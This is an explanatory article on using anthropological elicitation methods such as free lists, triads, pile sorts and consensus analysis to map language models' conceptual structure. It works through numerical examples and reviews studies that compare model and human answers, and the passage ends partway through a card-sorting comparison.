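# Ethnographic elicitation techniques for mapping the conceptual structure of language models

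## What anthropologists elicit, and how a model can be asked the same questions

Ethnographic elicitation techniques are short, structured interview tasks that anthropologists use to find out how a group of people organizes a subject. An interviewer might ask people to name all the illnesses they can think of, to sort cards with those names into piles, or to pick the odd one out of three. Researchers learn little from one answer, but the answers of a few dozen people together show which things they count as illnesses, which illnesses they regard as alike, and how much they agree. The techniques come from cognitive anthropology, the branch of anthropology that studies what communities know and how they organize it. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and responds to questions in writing, can do the same tasks, and researchers have begun to compare its answers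 with people's.

Anthropologists call the subject of such an interview a cultural domain, a set of items that members of a group regard as belonging together. Dengah, Brewis and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology*, give plants, colors and symptoms as examples, along with less tangible ones such as emotions, occupations and roles. The conceptual structure of a domain is the pattern of similarity, grouping and contrast among its concepts. An informant is whoever answers the questions. In interviews with people, it is obvious who that is, but a researcher studying models has to choose what to count as one informant, which may be a single sampled answer, a prompt wording, a persona or a whole model.

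### The members' categories and the researcher's

After the Second World War, the anthropologist George Peter Murdock was comparing hundreds of societies at Yale. Graduate students read ethnographies and coded each society's type of house wall, marriage and kinship system. According to the story that Boster retells as the field's creation myth in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, the students rebelled because the codes captured little of how members of a society understood themselves. They kept Murdock's taste for rigor and wanted formal methods that would recover the members' own view.

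The anthropologist Ward Goodenough went to the Chuuk islands of Micronesia in 1947 with some training in linguistics. Goodenough reasoned that learning how to behave must be much like learning how to speak, so an ethnographer should be able to write something like a grammar of social behavior. Kirch (2015) explains in *Ward H. Goodenough* that this became difficult because an account of kinship in Chuuk seemed to need an account of property first, and an account of property seemed to need the kin groups. Goodenough resolved this circularity by starting from property transactions and treating kin groups as products of earlier transactions.

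Linguistics also supplied the names for the two standpoints, "emic" and "etic", which come from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description records every difference of sound, while a phonemic one records only the differences that separate words in a particular language. English speakers pronounce the "p" in "pin" with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" without one, but hear the same sound. In Hindi, that puff can change the word. By analogy, an emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people described, and an etic one uses the observer's. According to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the terms entered anthropology in the 1960s and became less popular there as an analytical tool in the 1990s, though other disciplines still use them.

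The early cognitive anthropologists firmly favored the emic approach. Frake (1962), in *The ethnographic study of cognitive systems*, argued that investigators who order observations only by preconceived categories obscure the real content of a culture. In a discussion with Cole, Dore and colleagues (1977), Frake explained in more practical terms that a fieldworker has to find out what people are talking about, and that the cognitive anthropologists wanted an objective, replicable way to do it. They began with vocabulary because words are easy to collect.

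Their main tool at first was componential analysis, which breaks the meanings of a set of contrasting words into features. A prime example is Harold Conklin's 1962 analysis of pronouns in Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines. Three yes-or-no features (does the word include the speaker, does it include the hearer, is the group minimal) give eight combinations, and Hanunóo has exactly one pronoun for each. Few domains fit a set of features this neatly. A more serious problem was that two analysts could produce different sets of features that fitted the same words equally well, and they couldn't tell from the words which set the speakers used.

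Anthony Wallace and John Atkins had sorted English kin terms by absolute generation, which puts "grandfather" next to "father" and far from "grandson". In 1964, A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade proposed instead that reciprocal terms belong together, so that "grandfather" and "grandson" share the feature of being two generations away. To test this, they showed 116 high school students every possible triplet of eight male kin terms and asked which term differed most from the other two. The students judged reciprocal terms more similar, as Romney and D'Andrade had predicted.

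Boster thinks this particular conclusion is fragile. Given "grandfather", "father" and "grandson", most American English speakers pick "father" as the odd one out. When each term is preceded by "my", most pick "my grandson", presumably because they now think of actual people, two of them old and one young. So adding one word to the terms can change human informants' answers too.

Anthropologists started collecting similarity judgments and building their pictures of a domain directly from them, and componential analysis faded. In its memoir of Romney, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls systematic data collection and analysis his biggest impact. Boster also sees a loss, because Romney and D'Andrade had used the judgments to test a model built by other means, and once researchers built their models from the judgments, they mostly stopped running an independent test.

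### One domain from list to consensus

Anthropologists usually start with free lists to choose the items, then use sorts or triads to measure how similar the items are, and finally use consensus analysis to check whether the informants share one view. In *Culture… One Step at a Time*, Gatewood followed all three steps with 14 college students for the domain "kinds of fish".

The students had 90 seconds to write down every kind of fish they could think of. They produced 226 entries covering 115 kinds. Goldfish appeared on ten lists, trout and salmon on eight each, and only 43 kinds appeared on more than one. Gatewood picked 19 kinds for the next step. The students sorted the 19 names into piles by overall similarity, and in the following class they picked the odd one out from each of a series of triads. Across all pairs of fish, the similarities from the two tasks correlated at 0.74. Gatewood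 thought that respectable for a sample of 14, since the usual advice for pile sorts is to use 30 to 40 people.

The last step was consensus analysis, which estimates the shared answers, and how well each informant knows them, only from how much the informants agree. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, compare it to working out the answer key of a test while grading the people who took it. The class met the statistical criteria for a shared view on both tasks, but the students who knew most about fish were the least typical in their triad answers. The consensus came from students who knew rather little and agreed with one another.

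Maps like these can be useful outside a classroom. Dengah and colleagues cite a US fisheries project from the 1980s that used free lists and pile sorts to learn how recreational fishers saw different species. The researchers based a marketing campaign on the results, and follow-up studies found that fishers started eating species they had previously rejected, such as amberjack. This is some evidence that the elicited structure influenced behavior, although a good campaign might have worked even with a mediocre map.

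### Four fish, two maps

Every step after the free list depends on a few tools, which Gatewood's example of four fish can illustrate. One informant sees every possible triad of bass, trout, salmon and tuna and picks the odd one out in each. The informant picks bass twice (against salmon and trout, and against salmon and tuna), tuna once (against bass and trout) and trout once (against salmon and tuna). Each choice counts as a vote that the two remaining fish are alike. Every pair appears in two triads, so a pair's similarity is its votes divided by two.

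Gatewood also gives pile sorts by two informants, Fred and Janine. Fred puts bass with trout, and salmon with tuna. Janine puts bass, trout and salmon together as fish of lakes and streams, and tuna with the ocean fish. In this method, a pair's similarity is the share of informants who put both fish in the same pile.

A similarity matrix is the table that holds these numbers. It is symmetric, so one grid can hold two matrices, with the triad results below the diagonal and the pile results above it.

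| | Bass | Trout | Salmon | Tuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bass** | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Trout** | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Salmon** | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| **Tuna** | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | – |

Hierarchical clustering turns a matrix into a tree by joining the most similar items first. In the triad data, salmon and tuna join first, at a similarity of 1.0. The next step needs a rule for measuring how similar a group is to an item outside it. If the rule takes the average over members, trout is 0.25 similar to the salmon-tuna group and 0.5 similar to bass, so trout joins bass, and the two groups merge last, at 0.125. If the rule takes the closest member instead, trout is equally close to bass and to salmon, so everything merges at 0.5 and the two groups disappear. The same data can therefore produce different trees, and a clustering program will return a tree even for random numbers.

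Multidimensional scaling instead draws a map with similar items close together. The common nonmetric version fits only the order of the distances. The triad data fit on a single line, with tuna at 0, salmon at 1, trout at 3 and bass at 5. Salmon and tuna, the most similar pair, are then 1 apart, the two middling pairs are 2 apart, and the three pairs with no votes are 3, 4 and 5 apart. Programs report the remaining misfit as "stress", which runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1, and here it is 0. With more items, some misfit is normal. Gatewood's two-dimensional maps of 19 fish had stress of 0.15 for the piles and 0.20 for the triads. The method doesn't label the axes, so reading the line as "sea to fresh water" is the researcher's interpretation.

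The pile data also fit on a line, with bass and trout together at 0, salmon at 1 and tuna at 2. This line runs the other way and has a different length, but both differences are arbitrary. Procrustes comparison removes them by shifting, rescaling, rotating and if necessary flipping one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. It then measures how well the two maps match. For the two fish lines, the correlation after the flip is 0.90, or 0.82 squared. Correlating the six pairs in the two matrices directly gives only 0.54. The two methods give different results for the same eight or so judgments, which is a reason not to compare a Procrustes figure from one study with a matrix correlation from another.

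Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used the squared Procrustes correlation to measure how stable human conceptual structure is. They estimated the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from lists of features that Dutch-speaking Belgian students had produced years earlier, from triad choices by 18 American online workers, and from similarity ratings by 10 more. The feature lists matched the triads at 0.96 and the ratings at 0.84, and the triads matched the ratings at 0.72. These correlations are high for different tasks in different languages, but some of the agreement must be easy to achieve, because any method that separates tools from reptiles gets the largest distances on the map right.

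### What a language model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

Sampling means picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. At temperature *T*, the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. Suppose a model has to name the odd one out of three fish, and the scores are 2 for bass, 1 for trout and 0 for salmon. At a temperature of 1, it answers "bass" about 67% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 87%, at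 2 it falls to 51%, and close to 0 the answer is almost always "bass".

Suresh and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to list the features of each concept five times at a temperature of 0.7, so that the lists would differ. Treating these samples as informants is complicated because part of the variation among them comes from the temperature the researcher chose, whereas variation among five people's lists comes from the people themselves.

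After its main training, a model only continues text. If it is asked to list kinds of fish, it may well continue with more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, a step called instruction tuning, and usually also on judgments of which responses people prefer. This training makes the model do the task it is given, but it also makes an elicited list reflect the developer's choices as well as the text the model learned from. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on that text too.

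The model processes text through a stack of layers, often dozens. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. It computes the scores for the next token from the hidden state at the last layer. Someone who has the model's files can read the hidden states directly.

### Why ask from outside

The developers of many leading models offer access only through text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, so outsiders have to study the conceptual structure of these models through their answers.

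The other reason is to compare models with people. Earlier language technology gave each word a fixed position in a mathematical space and could not be asked questions. Suresh and colleagues recount that researchers gave such systems synonym tests by measuring the distance from the target word to each option and treating the nearest as the system's "choice". A current model can read the same instructions as human participants and answer in the same form, so the same analysis applies to both sets of answers. A model can also answer more questions. A full set of triads for 19 fish has 969 questions, far more than an informant will tolerate, but a researcher can put each one to a model in a fresh prompt so that earlier answers don't influence it.

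With these methods, Suresh and colleagues found that the structures they elicited from GPT-3 agreed less across tasks than the human structures did. GPT-3 is old now, and the finding may not hold for its successors. The design is also limited by its 30 concepts, which came from a Belgian study of human participants. Using them made the comparison possible, but people had decided what belonged in the domain before the model answered anything. By the standards of the Yale rebels, this is an etic start, because an emic approach would let the model name the items itself.

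## Free listing: what a model names, and in what order

In free listing, informants supply the items themselves. For example, an interviewer asks what kinds of fruit there are and writes down every answer in order. With enough lists, a researcher can see which items most people name, which come early and which tend to appear together.

Psychologists use almost the same task, called semantic fluency, in which a person has a minute or so to name as many animals as possible. The usual score is the number of correct words, and clinicians use the task to look for cognitive impairment. According to Wagner in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure*, researchers use fluency tasks to study memory and language processes, and free listing to study a domain's vocabulary and conceptual structure. Free association is looser than either because the informant says whatever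 a cue word brings to mind. For example, "apple" may lead to "pie", which isn't a fruit.

Wagner also tested whether free lists are reliable, using five sets of lists about music. The samples differed in language, time, place and participants, and one group of people did the task twice. The most important terms recurred in all five sets, and the more two samples had in common, the more similar their lists were. Most research on language models uses fluency tasks, which also produce ordered lists, so the same analysis applies.

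### Smith's salience index

The usual measure of salience, Smith's *S*, combines how often and how early people name an item. An item at rank *R* in a list of *L* items scores (*L* − *R* + 1)/*L* for that list, or 0 if the list omits it. *S* is the item's mean score over all lists. *Salience Counts* (Smith, Furbee and colleagues, 1995) ranked English color terms by an index of this kind, and the basic terms formed a distinct group.

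Three short lists of fruit show the arithmetic:

| List | Apple | Pear | Fig |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, pear, fig | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| apple, fig | 2/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| pear, apple | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| ***S*** | **0.83** | **0.56** | **0.28** |

Pear and fig each appear on two lists, but pear scores twice as high because it comes earlier. The index gives the same *S* of 0.5 to an item that half the informants name first and to one that everyone names around the middle of the list, so reporting the frequencies too helps to distinguish them. Long lists also carry more weight, because the scores within one list add up to (*L* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for ten items and 30.5 for sixty, so some researchers rescale every list to a total of 1.

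With three informants, pear's lead over fig could easily be luck. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, criticize most free-list research for comparing salience scores informally, with no measure of uncertainty. One of their remedies is bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing lists, with replacement, so some lists may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates *S* for that sample, repeats both steps many times, and uses the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval.

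The three fruit lists allow only 27 equally likely draws. Pear scores higher than fig in 20 of them, ties with it in 3, and scores lower in 4. This is weak evidence that pear is more salient in the group.

Bootstrapping also works for a model's lists, but the interval covers only the variation in those lists. A hundred lists from one prompt show how much the lists vary from sample to sample. At temperature 0, they will be nearly identical and the interval will shrink to almost nothing, even if a slightly different prompt would have produced another order. To generalize over wordings, a researcher has to collect lists for many wordings and resample the wordings.

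### How much the lists vary

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, ran the broadest test of variety in models' lists. They used phonemic fluency, the task of naming words that start with a given letter, in this case F. The task shows how much a model's repeated lists differ from one another, although words that start with F are not a cultural domain. They had lists from 106 people and prompted 34 models, some in several reasoning modes, to play each person in turn, giving the person's age, education and number of correct words.

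In 1,790 answers, the people produced 476 different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest with 226, and the least varied model analyzed, Grok 4.1 Fast, produced 62. Newer models were often less varied than older ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 words and Gemini 3 Pro produced 73. The effect of reasoning differed between developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total fell to 137 with reasoning, while GPT-5.2's rose from 139 at low reasoning effort to 158 at high effort.

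Mixing models didn't help much. When Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated person's list from a randomly chosen model, the groups averaged 179 different words, and none of 1,000 such groups had more than 214. The models' vocabularies overlapped too much. For an average pair, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. So ten models used as informants provide much less independent information than ten people would.

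How much this matters depends on what the lists are for. Of the 476 human words, 201 came from only one person each, and anthropologists usually drop such items before a pile sort anyway. Models can therefore be a decent source of a domain's core items even if they are a poor substitute for a population of informants.

### Networks of animals and fruits

Several research groups have turned lists into networks, in which words are points and links join related words. A common way to decide whether two words are related is to count how many informants name both. If 40 people name "lion", 30 name "tiger" and 24 name both, their similarity is 24 divided by the square root of 40 × 30, or 0.69. A filter then keeps only the strongest links.

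Researchers describe such a network with three main measures. Path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two words. Clustering is how often two neighbors of a word are also neighbors of each other. Modularity is how cleanly the network splits into separate groups. Psychologists call a network rigid if it has long paths, low clustering and high modularity.

Ye Wang and colleagues (2025) compared animal lists by 30 people with lists by models that played 30 occupations, such as chef. The models' networks were more rigid on all three measures. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) describe this study as their starting point. They compared 81 psychology students with 81 separate chats with GPT-4o, asking for animals, for fruit and vegetables, and for free associations with "building"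 and "notebook". GPT-4o's network was also more rigid than the students', and it broke apart sooner when the researchers removed its weaker links step by step.

In *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?*, Cınar, Robinson and Gedik (2026) made a comparison that is rare in this field, between GPT-5 and 20 literate and 24 illiterate Turkish adults, using lists of animals, fruits and household objects. The illiterate adults' semantic networks had the shortest paths and the highest clustering, and GPT-5's had the longest paths and the highest modularity. The researchers conclude that literacy spreads out people's semantic networks and that training on text alone exaggerates the effect.

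| Comparison | Path length: people | Path length: model | Clustering: people | Clustering: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domanti and colleagues, GPT-4o | 3.33–3.43 | 4.38 | 0.710–0.715 | 0.705 |
| Cınar and colleagues, GPT-5 and literate adults | 4.11 | 4.53 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, words with F | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Only comparisons within a row make sense, because the groups built their networks differently. Cınar and colleagues, for instance, linked words that followed each other in a list.

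The evidence for rigidity is weaker than it looks. In the Turkish study, GPT-5 named 149 items over the three categories, while literate adults named 63 and illiterate adults 39, and larger networks tend to have longer paths. The researchers also had no network figures for individual participants, so they simulated them from group averages. In one analysis, GPT-5's modularity differed clearly from the literate adults', but the difference was significant in only 6 of 100 repeat simulations. Domanti and colleagues avoided the problem of size by keeping only words that all groups shared to some extent. But the difference they found in clustering is tiny, and it reached significance because the test treated 1,000 resampled networks per group as the observations.

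Low variety also makes the similarity scores less informative. If every list from a model contains "lion", "tiger" and "penguin", all three pairs have a similarity of exactly 1, and the lists no longer show that lions are more like tigers than like penguins. The links then depend heavily on the less common animals that only some of the samples include, so a model with ordinary knowledge of animals could still produce an odd network.

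Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shorter paths than people when listing words beginning with F, so long paths are not a general feature of models' lists. It's also unclear what rigidity means for a model. In people, flexible networks are associated with original ideas. But when Domanti and colleagues asked for unusual uses of a shoe and a fork, GPT-4o's ideas were slightly more original than those of the less original half of the students, although its network was more rigid than theirs.

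### Steps from one animal to the next

*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) analyzes the lists directly instead of building networks. The researchers used animal lists that 82 people produced in three minutes, and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce lists in 30 occupational roles at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. They gave the models no time limit and instead drew the length of each list from the range of human lengths.

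They then used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They measured the size of the step from the list so far to each new animal, how far the animals were from the center of the list, and how unpredictable the step sizes were (entropy). People scored higher than all three models on every measure.

The entropy result is hard to interpret because the researchers first classed each step as large or small relative to the median of its own list. Every list therefore has about as many large steps as small ones, so entropy can vary little between lists unless the calculation also accounts for the order of the steps. The other two results are easier to understand. A model is more likely than a person to follow "lion" with "tiger" and less likely to jump to "herring".

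Paris-Colombo and colleagues had expected the opposite result because models' animals were further apart in the network studies. The two findings can both be true, because the methods measure different things. The networks show which animals appear in the same lists, and the steps show how similar consecutive animals in a list are according to an embedding. A model that always writes several big cats in a row will take small steps, however far apart the animals are in its network.

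### Whether early items are salient

Smith's index assumes that early items are more salient. This is plausible for people, who have to retrieve items from memory and name the accessible ones first. But Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane define salience as accessibility, importance or both, and the two can differ. Someone may name "cold" before "cancer" without thinking a cold is the more important illness.

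A time limit gives the order of a list some of its meaning, because people run out of time before they run out of animals. This doesn't apply to a model. Domanti and colleagues gave students and GPT-4o the same one-minute instruction but could enforce it only for the students. Cınar and colleagues enforced a limit by using ChatGPT's voice mode and counting the animals it named in 60 seconds. GPT-5 averaged 60, so the count mostly reflected how fast the voice speaks.

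List length distorts *S*. The illiterate Turkish adults named about 14 animals each. The 14th animal scores 1/14, or 0.07, on a list of 14, but 47/60, or 0.78, on GPT-5's list of 60. Comparing the two groups by *S* would make middling animals look far more salient for the model than for the adults. A simple fix is to score only the first ten items of every list.

Each item also affects the next one, because a model generates each word based on the list so far. Suppose a model writes "lion, tiger, leopard" 60% of the time and "dog, cat, rabbit" 40% of the time. Tiger then has an *S* of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40, the same as dog, even though the model never lists tiger first. People also list related items in runs. Optimal foraging theory compares them to animals that feed in one berry patch until it runs low and then move to another.

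Studies disagree about how closely models follow this pattern. *Towards a Path Dependent Account of Category Fluency* (2024) reports that a language model could match human lists once the researchers added a cue to switch to another group of animals. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* finds models' lists broadly consistent with optimal foraging, but Paris-Colombo and colleagues think their models switched between groups too rarely.

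A researcher can easily check for this effect in a model by asking for a single animal in a few hundred fresh prompts and comparing the frequencies with the *S* scores from full lists. Items that score high because they are listed after a related item, like the tiger above, will rank lower in the single-animal answers. The same check on people would require a few hundred participants.

Temperature also affects the *S* values. Suppose a model has to list apple, pear and fig, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the next word, and that it skips items it has already written. At a temperature near 0, it always writes them in that order, and the *S* values are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.87, 0.67 and 0.46, and at 2 they are 0.78, 0.67 and 0.55. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between apple and fig shrinks from 0.67 to 0.24. In this simple case, the order of the items can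 be informative, but the size of the differences depends largely on the temperature the researcher chooses.

Paris-Colombo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took human-sized steps at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.9 but had a human spread only at 0.6. GPT-4o didn't reach the human spread at any temperature. No model matched people on all three measures at any setting, so tuning the temperature until one measure looks human doesn't make the lists human in general.

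The assumption may be even weaker for models that reason before they answer. They can draft a list and sort it by type before answering, in which case the order reflects a decision about presentation. The first draft would be closer to what free listing is meant to capture, but developers don't always show it.

### An open question in nine countries

Google researchers used the listing approach on a much broader domain, people's own culture. The human answers come from *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. In one open question, the researchers asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. They call their open questions emic and their multiple-choice questions etic.

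*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, April 2026) compared the answers from nine of these countries (Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea) with what models write about the same countries. The comparison used eleven facets of culture, including architecture, cuisine, religious rituals, and values and beliefs. A Gemini model assigned the human answers to these facets. The researchers checked 258 of the labeled answers and judged 97% of the labels correct.

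Architecture and physical spaces made up an average of 45% of the labels, followed by social customs at 14% and cuisine at 7%. Cuisine was 14% in France but 1% in India, and architecture ranged from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan.

For the models, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 85 prompt templates based on questions in earlier research, each with a blank for the country. They sampled each template five times at temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 425 responses per country from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another Gemini model labeled the facets that appeared in each response. A model's profile for a country gives, for each facet, the number of responses that mention it divided by the total number of mentions.

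GPT-4o's profiles were the closest to the human ones for France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini's were the closest for the other six countries. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini showed no such trend. When the researchers subtracted the human profile from each model's profile, the remaining errors correlated between models at 0.968 to 0.977. They conclude that the models share a bias from similar training data, which they call a "tourist gaze", an outsider's focus on whatever is exotic and easy to consume.

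The coding is a serious problem for this conclusion. Under the published instructions, human answers get the one category that fits best, while models' responses get every facet that appears. Some of the published examples show several labels for one person, but the percentages include only one label per person. Brazil's figures all correspond to whole numbers of its 464 respondents, and these add up to exactly 464. So someone who named food, clothes and language was counted under only one of them, while a long response from a model could be counted under all eleven facets.

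This difference alone makes the models look flat and encyclopedic. If every response mentioned every facet, each facet would get 9%, and the error for architecture would be about −36 percentage points in all three models. The errors would then be similar mainly because the researchers subtracted the same human profile each time.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that each model spreads its mentions almost evenly across the eleven facets, with random deviations of about 2 percentage points (a variance of 4) that are unrelated to the other models' deviations. The average human percentages have a variance of about 145 across the facets, so the expected correlation between two models' errors is 145/(145 + 4), or 0.97. Three models with unrelated deviations could therefore produce the same figure, though the models may well share a bias. The errors of a perfectly even profile, which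 contains no information about any country, would be a useful baseline.

The questions also differed. People said what mattered most to them in their own culture, while the models got requests such as "Can you describe <country>?", and only 18 of the 85 templates mention culture. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues defend these prompts as closer to how people use models. That is a good reason to study the responses, but a model's answer to a request for everything it knows doesn't show what it would list as most important.

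An open question yields emic categories only if the analysis keeps the distinctions people make in their answers. Van Liemt and colleagues developed themes from the survey answers, whereas the later study adapted its facets from an existing framework. As a result, the later study coded a Japanese answer of "shrines and temples" as architecture, along with an Indian answer that named two Hindu holy sites. In Indonesia, only 3.5% of the labels were religious rituals, but when people in the same survey chose from a list the three identities that mattered most to their culture, 68% of Indonesians picked religion or tradition. The two questions aren't equivalent, and some traditions will have been coded as customs. Still, it seems likely that people named many of the "buildings" in the human profile because they are sacred.

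A free-list analysis would have kept "temple" and "shrine" as items, recorded their order and calculated their salience in each country. The researchers could also have asked some of the respondents to sort the most common items, to find out whether people group temples with palaces or with prayers.

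## Pile sorts: how a model groups items

Once free lists have supplied the items of a domain, a pile sort shows which of them informants group together. Researchers sometimes add items that weren't salient in the free lists. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati*, for example, added breast milk to the foods because of its nutritional importance. For people who can't read, Dengah and colleagues suggest cards with pictures.

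In a free pile sort, informants make as many piles as they like. In *Categorizations of Trust and Distrust in the Classifications and Social Representations*, pregnant and breastfeeding women in Spain received shuffled cards showing types of food, with no criterion for grouping them. The only rule was not to put every card in one pile. Some researchers also forbid giving every card its own pile, and many ask informants to label each pile.

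In a constrained pile sort, the researcher fixes the number of piles. In a successive pile sort, the informant splits or merges piles in stages. Website designers use pile sorting to plan menus and call it card sorting. Their "open" card sort is a free pile sort, and in a "closed" one the researcher sets the categories in advance. A Q-sort also uses cards, but the informant ranks statements on a fixed grid.

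### From piles to a tree

Suppose four people sort five answers from a survey about culture: temple, shrine, prayer, festival and palace.

| Sorter | Piles | Pairs put together |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | temple, shrine, prayer, festival / palace | 6 |
| Ben | temple, shrine, prayer / festival, palace | 4 |
| Chika | temple, shrine / prayer, festival / palace | 2 |
| Dev | temple, shrine, prayer, palace / festival | 6 |

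Ana separates religion from everything else. Ben separates worship from tourist attractions, Chika separates holy buildings from religious activities, and Dev sets the festival aside because it's the only noisy item.

As with the four fish, the researcher codes each pair of items as 1 if a sorter put them in the same pile and 0 if not, then averages across sorters. Three of the four sorters put temple with prayer, so that pair gets 0.75.

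| | Shrine | Prayer | Festival | Palace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temple** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Shrine** | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Prayer** | | | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Festival** | | | | 0.25 |

The researcher can then apply multidimensional scaling or clustering. When clusters are joined by average similarity, temple and shrine join first, at 1.00. Prayer joins them at 0.75, festival at 0.33 and palace last, at 0.25. So these four people group temple more closely with prayer than with palace.

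### Lumpers and splitters

Sorters who make a few large piles (lumpers) influence this tree more than those who make many small ones (splitters), because a pile of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ana and Dev each supply 6 of the 18 votes in the matrix, and Chika supplies 2. The imbalance grows with more cards. Sorting 20 cards into two piles of ten puts 90 pairs together, while sorting them into ten piles of two puts only 10 together.

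One possible correction is to divide each sorter's votes by the number of pairs that sorter put together, so that everyone's votes add up to 1. Temple and prayer then get 1/6 from Ana, 1/4 from Ben and 1/6 from Dev, or 0.58 in total. Prayer and festival get 1/6 from Ana and 1/2 from Chika, or 0.67. The tree now joins prayer to festival before temple and shows Chika's distinction between buildings and activities.

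It's not obvious which tree is better. Sharing a large pile is weaker evidence that two items are alike than sharing a small one, but the correction also makes each of Chika's pairs count three times as much as each of Ana's. In *Extracting summary piles from sorting task data*, Blanchard, Aloise and Desarbo complain that the usual analyses of sorting data depend on arbitrary transformations that influence the results, and this correction is a small example.

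Fixing the number of piles only partly solves the problem, because the number of pairs still depends on the pile sizes. Four piles of five cards contain 40 pairs, but one pile of 17 and three single cards contain 136. Fixing the number also hides how many piles the informants would have made by themselves.

Successive sorts are a better solution because every informant works through the same range of detail. An interviewer might first ask Chika to merge the two most similar piles. If Chika joins the holy buildings with the religious activities, the result is the same as Ana's sort. The interviewer then returns to Chika's original piles and asks for the most natural split. Chika separates prayer from festival, and only later temple from shrine. A pair's score is the number of stages, from two piles to four, at which its items are in the same pile. For Chika, temple and shrine score 3, prayer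 and festival score 2, the four pairs that combine a building with an activity score 1, and every pair with the palace scores 0.

Suppose Ana splits off the festival first and then prayer. Ana's scores then add up to 10 and Chika's to 9, compared with 6 and 2 in the free sort. The procedure also shows that the two agree about the palace and differ only about where prayer belongs. But the interview takes longer, and informants may have to make distinctions that mean little to them.

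The length of the procedure isn't a problem with a model, but the researcher has to decide whether to run all the stages in one conversation, where the first sort influences the rest, or each stage in a fresh prompt. With fresh prompts, the piles from different stages may not fit inside one another, which would complicate the calculations but help show how stable the model's groups are.

### Twenty-eight card sorts

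In the first comparison of a model's card sort with people's, Sauro and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT sort 40 e-commerce products that 200 people had also sorted. Both results had five categories, and on average 68% of the products in corresponding categories matched. The study used only one set of products, so we can't tell how well the result generalizes. Sauro and colleagues also assumed that each of the model's categories had one human counterpart.

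Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting Simulator*, made a much broader comparison, using 28 open card-sorting studies that professional designers had run on UXtweak, an online research tool. UXtweak's maker also funded the work. The studies had 1,399 participants, mostly in the US and UK, and covered subjects such as finance, healthcare and network configuration. The median study had 34 cards and 34 participants.

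The researchers tried four prompts, each asking the model to imagine that it represented the study's participants. The first asked for a separate sort by every participant. The second asked for a similarity matrix with the percentage of participants who would put each pair of items together. The third asked for a single sort that best summarized the whole group, and the fourth asked for the same sort but left out the participants' demographics and instructions. The researchers gave GPT-4o all four prompts. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 only the two single-sort prompts, because those models couldn't produce usable output for the others.

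Kuric and colleagues derived one set of human groups per study by averaging the participants' piles into a matrix, scaling it and applying a clustering algorithm. They then compared these groups with the model's using three measures. Normalized mutual information measures how well a card's group in one sort predicts its group in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two sorts match in which pairs of cards they put together. It is corrected for chance, so 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The third measure is the number of cards that would have to move to make the sorts identical.

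| What GPT-4o produced | Mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | Cards to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sort by each participant | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19.0 |
| A similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 | 12.0 |
| One sort for the group | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11.3 |
| One sort for the group, without context | 0.69 | 0.42 | 11.9 |

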